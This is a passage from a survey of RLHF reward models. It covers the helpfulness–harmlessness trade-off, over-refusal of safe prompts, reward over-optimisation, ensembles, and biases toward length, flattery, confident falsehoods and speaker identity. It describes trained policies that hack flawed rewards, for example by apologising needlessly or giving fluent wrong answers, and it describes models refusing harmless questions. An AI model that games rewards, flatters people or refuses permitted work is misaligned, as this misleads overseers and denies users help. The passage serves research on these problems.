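Chehbouni and colleagues argue that researchers have mistaken a flaw in the data for an inherent trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. In their survey of 100 prominent papers that cite Bai and colleagues, about half mention the trade-off. They say that these papers usually present it as an unavoidable result of making a model safe, although Bai and colleagues described it as a limitation of the data. They accept that the two qualities do conflict over some requests, such as instructions for killing someone, but they object to using that conflict to excuse an assistant that refuses a safe question because the question names a religion.

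XSTest supports this distinction. Telling someone how to kill a Python process harms nobody, so refusing is an error, and a model that stopped refusing would become more helpful without becoming less safe.

Refusing less can also be compatible with more safety. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered a technical question about igniting fireworks remotely, then refused a blunter request for the same details. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, use this example to argue for judging the response instead of the user's apparent intent. One of their reward models scores safety from 0 to 1, another scores helpfulness from 0 to 1, and training uses the product:

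reward = helpfulness × safety.

A clearly unsafe answer gets no reward, however useful it is. A safe answer gets a higher reward if it is more helpful, and a refusal scores higher for helpfulness if it is well explained and offers alternatives. If a bare refusal and an informative one are both fully safe but score 0.1 and 0.6 for helpfulness, their rewards are 0.1 and 0.6. A harmlessness score learned from the HH data might rank the bare refusal higher.

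In a controlled comparison, OpenAI trained two of its own models, identical except that one was trained to refuse and the other was trained with the new reward. On about 9,000 prompts drawn from ChatGPT use, the model trained with the new reward was safer on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses and about equally safe on plainly malicious ones, and its safe answers were more helpful. Both models are far larger than any in the HH experiments, but a good part of the conflict evidently came from training models to refuse.

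Two studies of newer training algorithms also report gains on both qualities at once. In *GD$^2$PO* (2026), usefulness and harmlessness scores tended to rise together during training. *ORPG* (2026) gained more from coordinating updates that helped both objectives than from managing those that conflicted. But neither result rules out a trade-off, because a policy that is poor at both tasks can improve at both for a long time before further gains in one require losses in the other.

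Other evidence suggests that part of the conflict will persist. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) attributes over-refusal to surface features that safe requests share with harmful training examples. Adding safe requests with those features to the training data reduced over-refusal and still cut the success rate of attacks on one test from 85% to 10%. When the added requests were less similar to the harmful ones, attacks succeeded less often but refusals increased, a tension the paper calls inherent. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that strengthening the internal signals that make language models refuse increased refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts, with the largest difference between them at moderate strengths. Both findings concern models that already confuse the two kinds of request, so they show that the confusion is hard to undo but don't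 show that it is unavoidable.

User preferences are a more persistent obstacle. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 people rated 3,840 responses while playing users with harmless or malicious motives. They liked full answers best whatever their assigned motive, and those playing malicious users reacted especially badly to refusals. A reward model trained only on users' satisfaction would therefore learn to reward responses that help with harm.

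Helpfulness and harmlessness thus seem to conflict regardless of the dataset in a small number of cases, where what the user wants would threaten someone else's safety. Most of the small HH models' errors occur in other cases.

### Larger models, separate models or better labels

Moving to a larger model is the simplest remedy, and in the SmolLM2 family it removes most of the accuracy lost to mixing. It does less about over-refusal, as the XSTest results by size show. Zheng and colleagues found related problems in five reward models with 8 to 27 billion parameters and in GPT-4o used as a judge. Among the ways of not fully answering, people preferred a response that gave general information without usable details, which produced less than half the negative reaction of a flat refusal. The reward models often ranked it last. (There may be a case for doing so, since the study defines this kind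 of response as deliberately vague and without any open statement that it is holding something back.)

Training separate models, as *Safe RLHF* does, keeps the two qualities from competing for the same neurons and lets a developer set the balance. With HH specialists, however, this doesn't solve the problem, because the harmlessness-only models prefer the refusal for almost every XSTest question and the helpfulness-only models prefer the answer for almost every one. A weighted sum of their scores wouldn't depend much on whether the request is dangerous either, unless the gaps between the refusal's and the answer's scores differ in size between safe and unsafe questions. Without such a difference, changing the weight would mostly shift the sum from favoring refusal for every question to favoring the answer for every question.

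A separate harmlessness model also has weaknesses. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* points out that when both replies are harmless, a comparison still forces the model to treat one as more harmful. It also found that the cost model in *Safe RLHF* penalised certain words regardless of context. Training two completely separate models may also waste information. *Pragma-VL* (2026) scores helpfulness and safety with two output heads on one shared network, and cites a proof that joint training gives a lower error in the long run than training each head independently.

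Some developers add a separate check for refusals. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) averages the score of an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model with GPT-5-mini's judgment of whether the response is a refusal. This works only on prompts already known to be harmless, because on a dangerous prompt it would reward the wrong response.

Better labels look like the most promising remedy for a small model. On the RMB benchmark, an older Skywork model with 27 billion parameters picked the most helpful response 63.1% of the time and the most harmless one 59.9% of the time. Liu and colleagues trained a 600-million-parameter model on curated pairs, and it beat the Skywork model by 5 points on helpfulness and 9 on harmlessness. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model in the same series as the smaller model scored 82.3% on helpfulness and 82.8% on harmlessness.

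The missing refusal examples are safe questions with alarming words, where an answer should beat a refusal, and harmful questions where a useful explanation should beat a curt "no". A reward model also needs judgements of both helpfulness and harmlessness on the same prompts, so that it can't tell from the topic which one applies. BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF already label each pair of responses for both qualities. Repeating the 54-model experiment on one of these datasets would show how much of the 6-point drop at 135 million parameters comes from the size of the network and how much from the HH data.

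## What happens when an assistant is trained hard against a small reward model

Even an accurate reward model overrates some responses. These mistakes lower its test accuracy by only a few points, but they matter much more in training, which pushes the policy toward high-scoring responses whether they are good or just overrated. Harder training makes the policy produce more overrated responses. Past some point, the score keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls. Researchers call this over-optimisation, or reward hacking.

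*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy kept exploiting this pattern until training collapsed.

### How a rare mistake takes over

An invented example shows how this can happen in best-of-n sampling. Suppose 99% of a policy's responses are ordinary, with an average quality of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model gives each a score equal to its quality. The other 1% are needless apologies with a quality of −1, but the reward model gives each a score of 5. Ordinary responses almost never score that high, so an apology is almost always selected if the samples include one.

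| n | Chance that an apology wins | Average score of the winner | Average quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| 4 | 4% | 1.19 | 0.95 |
| 16 | 15% | 2.25 | 1.36 |
| 64 | 47% | 3.60 | 0.76 |
| 256 | 92% | 4.83 | −0.71 |

At n = 16, most of the score reflects real quality. At n = 64, error accounts for 2.84 of the 3.60 points, and at n = 256 the highest-scoring response is worse on average than one picked at random. The scores alone don't show this, and a benchmark wouldn't either, because this reward model would rank about 98% of random pairs correctly.

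Reinforcement learning can make the problem worse because PPO makes each rewarded apology more likely next time, whereas best-of-n can only select apologies the policy already writes.

Ordinary random error is less dangerous. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work through the case where the score equals quality plus an independent, normally distributed error. The share of any gain in score that is real quality is then

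variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error).

If quality and error vary equally, half of each gain in reward is a real gain in quality. If the error has twice the standard deviation, only a fifth of the gain is real. In either case, quality never falls, however hard the policy searches. For quality to fall, the errors have to be largest in the highest-scoring responses, as with the apologies.

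### The split-data test

In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic split their comparison data in half and trained a reward model on each half. They trained policies against one reward model and scored them with the other. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, then diverged.

They ran the test with seven sizes of policy, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. In one set of runs, a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained every policy. In the other, each policy trained against a reward model of its own size. Larger reward models held up better, and policies trained against the small ones eventually did poorly when a 52-billion-parameter model graded them. (Small policies were also harder to train stably, perhaps because the reward models had learned almost entirely from responses by much larger ones.)

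For much of training, the reward score rose in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Later studies therefore often plot quality against that square root.

The split test probably understates the problem. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that both of Anthropic's reward models had base models trained on the same text, which limits how much they differ. In their experiments, they found less over-optimisation when they measured it with a larger reward model trained on the same kind of comparisons than when they used a language model that had never seen the preference data.

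### Measuring the curve with a gold reward model

Measuring the decline precisely would take a very large number of human judgements. Gao and colleagues instead used a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model, in place of human judges and treated its scores as true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. Finally, they optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and tracked its score from the gold model.

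The gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the results:

best-of-n: gold gain = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold gain = d × (α − β × log d)

α sets how quickly quality improves at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and declines more gradually, returning to zero at about 7.4 times the KL of its peak.

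If α were 1 and β were 0.2 (invented values), the best-of-n peak would come at a KL of 6.25, which takes about 1,400 responses per prompt. A developer who samples 16 would stay far below that KL. Halving β would double the height of the peak and move it to four times the KL.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it in a new experiment up to n = 60,000. The formula predicted the new results well, which is much better evidence for it than a good fit to the data used to choose it.

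Larger proxies had a smaller β. In reinforcement learning, α barely changed with proxy size, so a larger reward model mainly made the decline later and milder. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size stayed close to chance. Beyond that, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Repeating the same comparisons four times did not raise the gold score, while using four times as many new comparisons helped substantially.

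A larger policy did not exploit the proxy faster. A 6-billion-parameter policy had less to gain than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL.

Reinforcement learning needed a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the policy and to over-optimise it. A safe KL for one method is therefore a poor guide for the other. Gao and colleagues suggest this is partly because a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward.

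The experiment's main weakness is the gold model. Its labels contained no noise, and any mistake it shares with the proxies counts as quality. The curves also leave out cases where people's labels fail to reflect what they want.

### What later studies confirmed and revised

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found one using Qwen3 proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, had each one choose among up to 8,192 responses per prompt, and recorded the highest gold score at any n. If M is the number of comparisons, the peak followed

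peak gain = a + b × √(log M).

This formula explained 99.2% of the variation for the smallest proxy, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. A plain logarithm did almost as well, at 99.0%, so the steeply diminishing returns are better established than the exact curve. The formula predicts that doubling a dataset of 160,000 comparisons, about the size of the HH data, would raise the peak only a tenth as much as going from 600 to 160,000 did.

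They also derived an upper limit on the gain, assuming that the quality of responses is normally distributed with standard deviation σ:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × the smaller of KL and log(1 + 2pM)),

where p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once the KL exceeds the second quantity, moving further from the starting policy cannot raise the limit, and the policy risks over-optimising. Ten times as much data raises that threshold by only about 2.3. Nobody knows p for a real dataset, so a developer can use the result to decide how much to loosen a KL limit as the data grow, but not where to set it in the first place.

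The same pattern held when noise made about a third of the labels differ from the gold model's true ranking. It also held for a method that reweights existing responses to imitate ideal reinforcement learning. But Aouad and colleagues did not train a policy or use human labels.

Policies trained with DPO, which uses no separate reward model, also get worse as they move far from their starting point, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). The survey also reports that reward models that reason in writing before giving a verdict beat versions that give only the verdict on validation data. This advantage shrinks, and often reverses, once a policy trains against them.

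### Why the policy's own family matters

RewardBench 2 scores predict best-of-16 results well but PPO results much less reliably, and the PPO experiments suggest some reasons. Malik and colleagues started from an 8-billion-parameter policy, Tulu 3 SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Training it with DPO on the preference data they used for their reward models raised the average to 60.3. PPO with suitable reward models reached about the same average, and the best run scored higher.

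Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each run. A reward model that led to a steep decline late in training could therefore look as good as one that didn't, if both policies peaked at the same level. They also cite earlier work showing that accuracy isn't enough. If a reward model gives all of a policy's responses nearly the same score, PPO has little to learn from, even when the responses are ranked correctly.

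The drop from mismatched models is more surprising because the models were closely related. One of the mismatched reward models started from Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct, which has the same base model as Tulu 3 and differs only in its later training. Changing the strength of the KL penalty did not close the gap, and other benchmarks did not predict it either.

A GPT-2 reward model is much further from a modern policy than that. Malik and colleagues tested only reward models that split text into tokens the same way as the policy, which rules out GPT-2, so their results don't show how large the loss would be. But Ray2333's models have both of the mismatches that hurt PPO. They start from a different model than the policy does, and their training prompts differ from the policy's unless the policy is trained on HH-style conversations. They were also trained on responses from 2021 and 2022 assistants.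 A modern policy writes better responses than most of those before it is trained against the reward model, and reward models trained on the HH data are least accurate on the best responses.

Training can still be useful despite a mismatch. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 policy with reward models built on T5, a different family, and got useful gains, though they had no matching reward model for comparison. Lee and colleagues' policy, trained on the two GPT-2 rewards, also did well under other graders, except that it refused innocent questions.

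The GPT-2 reward models are safer for ranking a handful of responses than for PPO. For PPO, it is safer to retrain the reward model from the policy's own starting model. If that model is too large, a small model from the same family would at least keep the tokens the same, though these experiments did not test that option.

### KL penalties and early stopping

The usual safeguard is the KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy moves away from its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty made the policy settle closer to that starting point, much as stopping early would, but did not improve the gold score at any given KL distance. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

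A penalty strong enough to prevent the decline can also prevent much of the improvement. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained a 1.4-billion-parameter policy with 44-million-parameter reward models and flipped 25% of the labels, roughly the error rate that several studies suggest for the HH data. With a single reward model, they needed a penalty weight of 0.2 to eliminate over-optimisation, which considerably reduced the policy's final quality. Yang and colleagues used the same weight with the GPT-2 rewards in Rewards-in-Context, although the effect of a given weight depends on the scale of the reward scores.

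Early stopping takes no extra resources, but the developer has to know when quality has peaked. The training score can't show this, and a grader trained on the same comparisons may detect the peak too late. Human comparisons of saved checkpoints are the most reliable check. With 300 comparisons per checkpoint, chance can shift a win rate by about 6 percentage points either way, so this check can detect a collapse but not a slow decline.

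### Ensembles of small reward models

If several reward models make different mistakes, a response that fools one of them may not fool the rest. Coste and colleagues trained five on the same data with different random seeds and compared three ways of combining their scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement,

reward = mean − λ × variance.

Suppose five reward models give one response scores of 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1, and give another response scores of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6. Both responses average 2.0. Taking the lowest score gives 1.9 for the first response and 1 for the second. With λ at 0.5, the third method subtracts half the variance from the average. This gives about 2.0 for the first response and 0 for the second, whose scores have a variance of 4.

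In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses, ensembles of 44-million-parameter models improved final quality over the average single model by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The two cautious methods showed no over-optimisation. Taking the plain mean of the scores did lead to over-optimisation when the labels were noisy, since one very high score can still raise the mean. In PPO, the cautious methods reduced over-optimisation but needed a small KL penalty to eliminate it. A weight of 0.01, a twentieth of what a single model needed, was enough to do this without noticeably reducing quality. Ensembles still helped when each member had 1.3 billion parameters.

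A developer who combines reward models has to align their scores first, because each model's overall score level for a prompt is arbitrary. Otherwise the lowest of five scores may come from the model with the lowest level. Eisenstein and colleagues added a small term to the loss that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero. With downloaded models, subtracting each model's average score over several responses to the same prompt would have a similar effect.

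Eisenstein and colleagues got less encouraging results than Coste and colleagues. They used real human labels, including half of the base tranche of the HH helpfulness data. They pretrained five T5 models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, then trained each one five times on the comparisons. The 25 reward models at each size had almost the same accuracy on held-out pairs, but when two from different pretraining runs each picked the best of the same 16 responses, their picks differed more than half the time.

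Ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs worked best. On a summarisation task, policies using 3-billion-parameter reward models beat the starting policy 85.3% of the time with a single model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared a pretraining run, and 90% with an ensemble whose members came from different runs. On the HH data, both kinds of ensemble beat single models in best-of-32, but did not differ significantly from each other.

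No ensemble removed the mistakes that all its members shared. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses contained lists. After training, about half of the policy's responses contained them, even with an ensemble of five separately pretrained reward models. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical reason. As an ensemble grows, independent errors cancel, but the policy still aligns with whatever bias remains in the average.

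Open reward models built on different pretrained models, such as GPT-2, DeBERTa and Qwen3, offer some of the diversity that Eisenstein and colleagues had to pretrain their own models to get. But if they were all trained on the HH data, they will share any errors that its few dozen main annotators made consistently.

Running several small models can also be unnecessary. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), one 1.3-billion-parameter network with three reward heads performed about as well as three separate networks. But the heads share nearly all their parameters, so they seem unlikely to catch a mistake that comes from the shared part of the network.

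### Too much caution, and more selective caution

Guarding against the worst case can lower the gold score more than over-optimisation does. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) compares four training methods by the highest gold score each reached. PPO reached 1.20 and GRPO 1.27. A standard robust method, which maximises the lowest reward the policy could receive if the scores were wrong by up to a set amount, reached only 0.79.

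Their own method reached 1.43. It allows for the same errors but minimises regret, the gap between the policy and the best one a developer could have chosen knowing the true rewards. An error that would make every policy look bad adds little regret, so the method guards against it less. Using the lowest score in an ensemble is also less cautious than the standard method, since it considers only the mistakes of five trained models. That may be why it worked well for Coste and colleagues.

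Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, are cautious only about individual responses whose scores look fragile. Because GRPO compares each score with the group's average, a small scoring error near that average can push the policy in the wrong direction. They calculate how far the weights of the reward head would have to move to reverse the direction:

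margin = distance of the score from the group average / distance of the hidden state from the group average.

The update for each response is then multiplied by 1 − ε/margin, where ε sets the level of caution. Suppose two responses have hidden states at a distance of 2 from the average, and their scores are 0.5 and 0.1 above the average score. Dividing by the distance gives margins of 0.25 and 0.05. With ε at 0.05, the first response keeps 80% of its update and the second has no effect. A response with a smaller margin would have its update reversed.

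In most settings, this method gave policies a higher win rate under the gold model than ordinary training, an ensemble, or either of two other methods. It needs only one reward model and no access to that model's training data, so it suits a downloaded model. But it can't detect an error that the reward model makes confidently, such as a score of 5 for an apology.

### Fresh comparisons from the current policy

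New labels can correct errors that a reward model makes confidently. If the policy has started to apologise for everything, people comparing its latest responses will prefer the ones that don't, and the next reward model will learn that preference. Anthropic's weekly retraining worked this way. Bai and colleagues mixed each batch of new comparisons with the old ones and trained new reward models and policies. They also collected responses from several checkpoints at once, because a heavily trained policy writes less varied responses.

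Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning curve to estimate the benefit. If training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score rises by

β × d × log k.

Two rounds add 0.69 × β × d, three add 1.10 × β × d and four add 1.39 × β × d, so each extra round adds less than the one before. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round and that the distances can be summed.

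Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of iterated RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy, reward models based on 70- and 160-million-parameter networks, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 instructions. In the first round, the gold score collapsed below zero once the KL passed about 200, but by the fourth it stayed positive even at high KL. Most methods improved little after the third round, and all still showed some over-optimisation.

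Training each new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked best. Using only the latest batch, or a fixed-size sample from all batches, gave clearly lower scores. Averaging the reward models from successive rounds also did worse than pooling the data, though with the 160-million-parameter models an ensemble came close by the fourth round.

The starting policy also mattered. Wolf and colleagues got the most reliable results by restarting each round from the original policy. When they continued from the latest policy instead, it over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered, even with newer reward models. Its responses had become too uniform for further training to find better ones. Blending the latest policy's parameters with earlier ones helped on average, but did not fix the runs that had over-optimised most.

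## What reward scores respond to besides helpfulness and harmlessness

Reinforcement learning amplifies whatever a reward model scores too highly, so developers need to know which features raise a score without improving the response. Researchers usually test for this by changing one feature, such as length or a single phrase, and keeping the rest of the response the same.

### Length and formatting

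*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is a test that separates substance from style. It has a right and a wrong response to each of 1,327 prompts about general knowledge, safety, mathematics and code. GPT-4o wrote most of both the right and the wrong responses, so a reward model can't do well just by recognising the stronger model's writing. Every response comes in three versions: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. In the chat part, the right responses average 40, 351 and 423 tokens respectively.

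Comparing every right version with every wrong version gives nine pairs per prompt: three easy (style favours the right answer), three normal, and three hard (style favours the wrong answer). A reward model whose scores depended only on substance would be about equally accurate on all three groups.

An 8-billion-parameter reward model gave a score of 4.48 to a correct answer explaining that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the answer wrong but only lowered the score to 4.47. Adding an almost uninformative closing phrase about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics then raised the wrong answer's score to 4.66, an increase 19 times as large as the drop caused by the error.

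The table shows RM-Bench accuracy as Liu and colleagues reported it for their Skywork models and some older ones.

| Reward model | Parameters | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 | 1.7 billion | 93.0 | 83.4 | 59.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 | 8 billion | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama | 1 billion | 91.3 | 79.9 | 57.8 |
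| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama | 3 billion | 91.5 | 84.1 | 67.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama | 8 billion | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |
| First-generation Skywork, Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 |
| INF-ORM, Llama | 70 billion | 92.1 | 80.0 | 54.0 |

The smallest model loses 35.5 points between the easy and hard pairs, and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model loses 21.8. A rough calculation can explain this by assuming that an elaborate style adds a fixed bonus to the score and that the score gap due to substance is normally distributed across pairs. The bonus then equals about three quarters of the average substance gap for the smallest model and about two fifths for the larger one. The larger model gives style roughly a quarter less weight and also separates right from wrong more clearly, and the two improvements contribute about equally.

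Small size makes the problem worse but doesn't cause it. INF-ORM has more than 100 times as many parameters as the smallest Skywork model but does no better on the hard pairs. When RM-Bench came out in 2024, 13 of its 20 leading models scored below 50% on the hard pairs. The best model overall got only 28% of the hard mathematics pairs right, so it usually preferred the more elaborate wrong solution. The starting model also matters. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Llama model, trained on the same data as the Qwen3 one, loses only 10.5 points.

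A model can also have the opposite bias. SOLAR, a 10.7-billion-parameter chat model among the leading 20, scored 57.5% on easy pairs and 69.4% on hard ones, so it favoured plain, short answers.

Training data probably explain much of this. Liu, Yao and colleagues compared reward models from one family, each trained on 60,000 pairs from a different dataset. The model trained on HH data had the highest average accuracy (60.1%), and the one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, had the lowest (52.2%). HH replies are mostly short, so a model trained on them has less opportunity to learn to favor long, formatted replies. It could still learn a milder length bias in both directions, because the chosen reply tends to be longer in the helpfulness half of the data and shorter in the harmlessness half.

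RM-Bench's hard pairs are somewhat artificial. Few users choose between a 40-token correct answer and a 489-token answer with one planted error, and many would miss the error. *BiasReducer* (2026) adds a test based on real votes. It keeps pairs in which people preferred the shorter response and the longer one was at least 1.3 times as long, with at least as much Markdown.

### Lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness

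Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested length, list formatting, technical jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. For each feature, they had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to each of 100 questions to exaggerate the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. Comparing the two rewrites is fairer than comparing a rewrite with the original, because both rewrites carry the same traces of rewriting. Three people judged each pair.

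Four reward models, including a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, scored the pairs. On average, they gave the higher score to the version with a list 89.5% of the time and to the wordier version 60.1% of the time. The bias toward lists is mostly not a problem, since people liked the lists too, and the models' choices differed from the human majority's on only about 15% of those pairs. On jargon and vagueness, they differed more than half the time, which is worse than chance. These results are averages over models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, so they don't show whether the small ones did worse.

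All four models were trained on the same Skywork preference data, which could be the source of some of the bias. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, annotators chose the response with a list in 65.5% of the pairs where only one response had a list, and the response with jargon in 54.4% of the pairs where only one used jargon.

The Bradley-Terry loss turns a 54.4% preference for jargon into a score gap of log(0.544/0.456), or 0.18, in its favour. A gap this small rarely changes which response wins when the two differ clearly in quality, but it decides every pair when they have the same content, as in this experiment. The percentages therefore show how consistently a model favours a feature, but are a poor guide to how strongly it does.

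The reward models chose flattering answers about as often as people did, roughly half the time. Three commercial chat models that Bharadwaj and colleagues used as judges chose them 75% to 85% of the time. Replacing a small reward model with a large chat model as the grader could therefore make the bias toward flattery worse.

### Correcting for style

One remedy for a bias toward a feature such as length is to add training pairs in which only the rejected response has that feature. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither response had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response, and trained the reward models further on the new pairs. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 points on vagueness, 17.1 on jargon and 3.4 on length, and RewardBench scores barely changed. Disagreement rose by 4 to 5 points on lists and flattery, because the models had favored these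 no more than people did and the new pairs overcorrected. This is a reason to measure how much people like a feature before training a model against it.

Other methods adjust the scores without changing the training. Suppose a reward model adds 0.3 points for every 100 tokens, whatever they contain. It gives 2.0 to a 400-token answer and 1.5 to a 100-token answer. Subtracting the length bonus leaves 0.8 and 1.2, so the short answer now scores higher. This takes little compute and works on a downloaded model, but it also penalises answers that are long because they contain more information. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) corrects for five style features while the model is scoring, and measures them with counts such as the number of characters or paragraph breaks. *SteerRM* (2026) looks for style features in the model's internal activations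 instead.

Some recent models may need little correction for length. *One Bias After Another* (2026) applied a length correction to several of them, including Skywork's 0.6-billion-parameter model, and the correction changed the scores of shorter responses by less than 10%. Two of Skywork's 8-billion-parameter models showed signs of having overcorrected for length. If length has little effect on these models' scores, their errors on RM-Bench's hard pairs may come more from formatting and detail.

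Removing one bias can strengthen another. Long answers tend to sound confident and agree with the user, and all three features carry some information about quality. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that penalising length can push the policy further towards the remaining features, most likely flattery and expressed confidence. A developer who corrects for length should test for both afterwards.

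### Confident mistakes

In 2022, Anthropic's reward models got wrong an example about American elections from a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. A user asks how presidential elections work. In the better response, the assistant apologises, admits that it doesn't know and suggests a web search. In the worse one, it claims to have looked this up on a government website and explains the Electoral College in three fluent paragraphs. It says that there are 270 electors and that a candidate needs 250 to win, but the real numbers are 538 and 270.

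Anthropic's largest reward model, with 52 billion parameters, strongly preferred the false answer. It was also confidently wrong on two other questions in the test, which likewise paired an honest but unhelpful reply with a polished, misleading one. So this failure isn't specific to small models.

The training data are part of the cause. Anthropic told its crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful but didn't expect them to check many facts. A worker who doesn't know how many electors there are will probably prefer three paragraphs to "I don't know". The example was also unusual for the model because Anthropic's researchers wrote both responses by hand, while the training pairs contained text from language models.

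The false answer in this pair is also longer and more detailed, and it cites a source, so the pair alone doesn't show that the model rewards confidence itself. The benchmark JudgeBiasBench, which *BiasReducer* uses, has separate sets of pairs for length, assertiveness and appeals to authority, so researchers can use it to measure each effect on its own.

Fact-checked labels like Skywork's should help, but a small model that never learned the number 538 still can't catch the mistake. Small size therefore probably hurts more when judging facts than when judging style or wording.

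### A sentence about the speaker

Reward scores can also depend on who seems to be speaking. Anthropic also tested its 2022 reward models for gender bias, using short dialogues that completed sentences about 76 occupations, such as "The CEO was a lady". Replacing a gendered term with its opposite-gender counterpart changed the score no more than replacing it with another term of the same gender.

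Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) used a blunter test in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* and found large effects. They put a sentence such as "I am a woman." or "I am a man." in front of a response. First they compared two copies of the same response with different prefixes. Then they put different prefixes on the better and the worse response to a question and measured the change in accuracy.

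In the main example, a 7-billion-parameter model learned from Reddit users' votes on legal advice, which are part of SHP. It scored a response that began with "I am a woman." higher than the identical response without it 98.8% of the time. Adding that sentence to the worse response lowered accuracy from 79% to 61%, and adding it to the better response raised accuracy to 88%.

The table gives averages over all the gender comparisons for five of the seven starting models, each trained on the legal advice data.

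| Starting model | Parameters | Accuracy without prefixes | How often the favoured prefix wins | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 350 million | 70.6% | 94% | 4.2 points |
| Flan-T5 large | 780 million | 79.5% | 98% | 11.0 points |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 79.5% | 92% | 13.9 points |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 79.1% | 94% | 5.3 points |
| Llama 2 | 13 billion | 81.9% | 87% | 5.8 points |

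The fourth column overstates the bias. When two responses differ only in the prefix, a model with even a slight preference for it will pick the prefixed response nearly every time, as with jargon. The change in accuracy is more informative, and it doesn't follow model size. The smallest model is among the least affected, though Kumar and colleagues attribute this to its lower baseline accuracy. Their reward models read both responses at once, so the results may not apply exactly to models that score one response at a time.

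The direction of the bias depended on the training data. Models trained on SHP scored responses prefixed with "I am a woman." above those with "I am a man.", and "I am black." above "I am white.", and gave responses with no prefix the lowest scores. Models trained on the HH data gave responses with no prefix the highest scores, which makes sense because an assistant in those conversations has no reason to state its gender. They also tended to score "I am white." above "I am black.", though these results were noisier. Prefixes changed accuracy by around 10% on the full HH data and by much less on the harmlessness half.

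The models differed in which prefixes they preferred before preference training, but they preferred the same ones after training on the same data. This is good evidence that the bias came from the preference data rather than the starting models.

The effect of prefixes is fairly easy to reduce. Kumar and colleagues added three copies of each training pair with randomly chosen prefixes and kept the original label, so the prefix no longer predicted the label. Accuracy then depended far less on the prefix and fell only slightly on normal pairs. Training with racial prefixes also reduced the effect of gender prefixes, though less than training with gender prefixes did.

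### Scoring every word in the vocabulary

Tests like these find only the biases that researchers think to look for. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, got round this with exhaustive token search:

1. Choose a question that one word can answer, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"
2. Give the reward model that question with a single token as the whole response, and record the score.
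3. Repeat for every token in the model's vocabulary, which means about 128,000 for Llama 3 and 256,000 for Gemma.
4. Sort the tokens by score.

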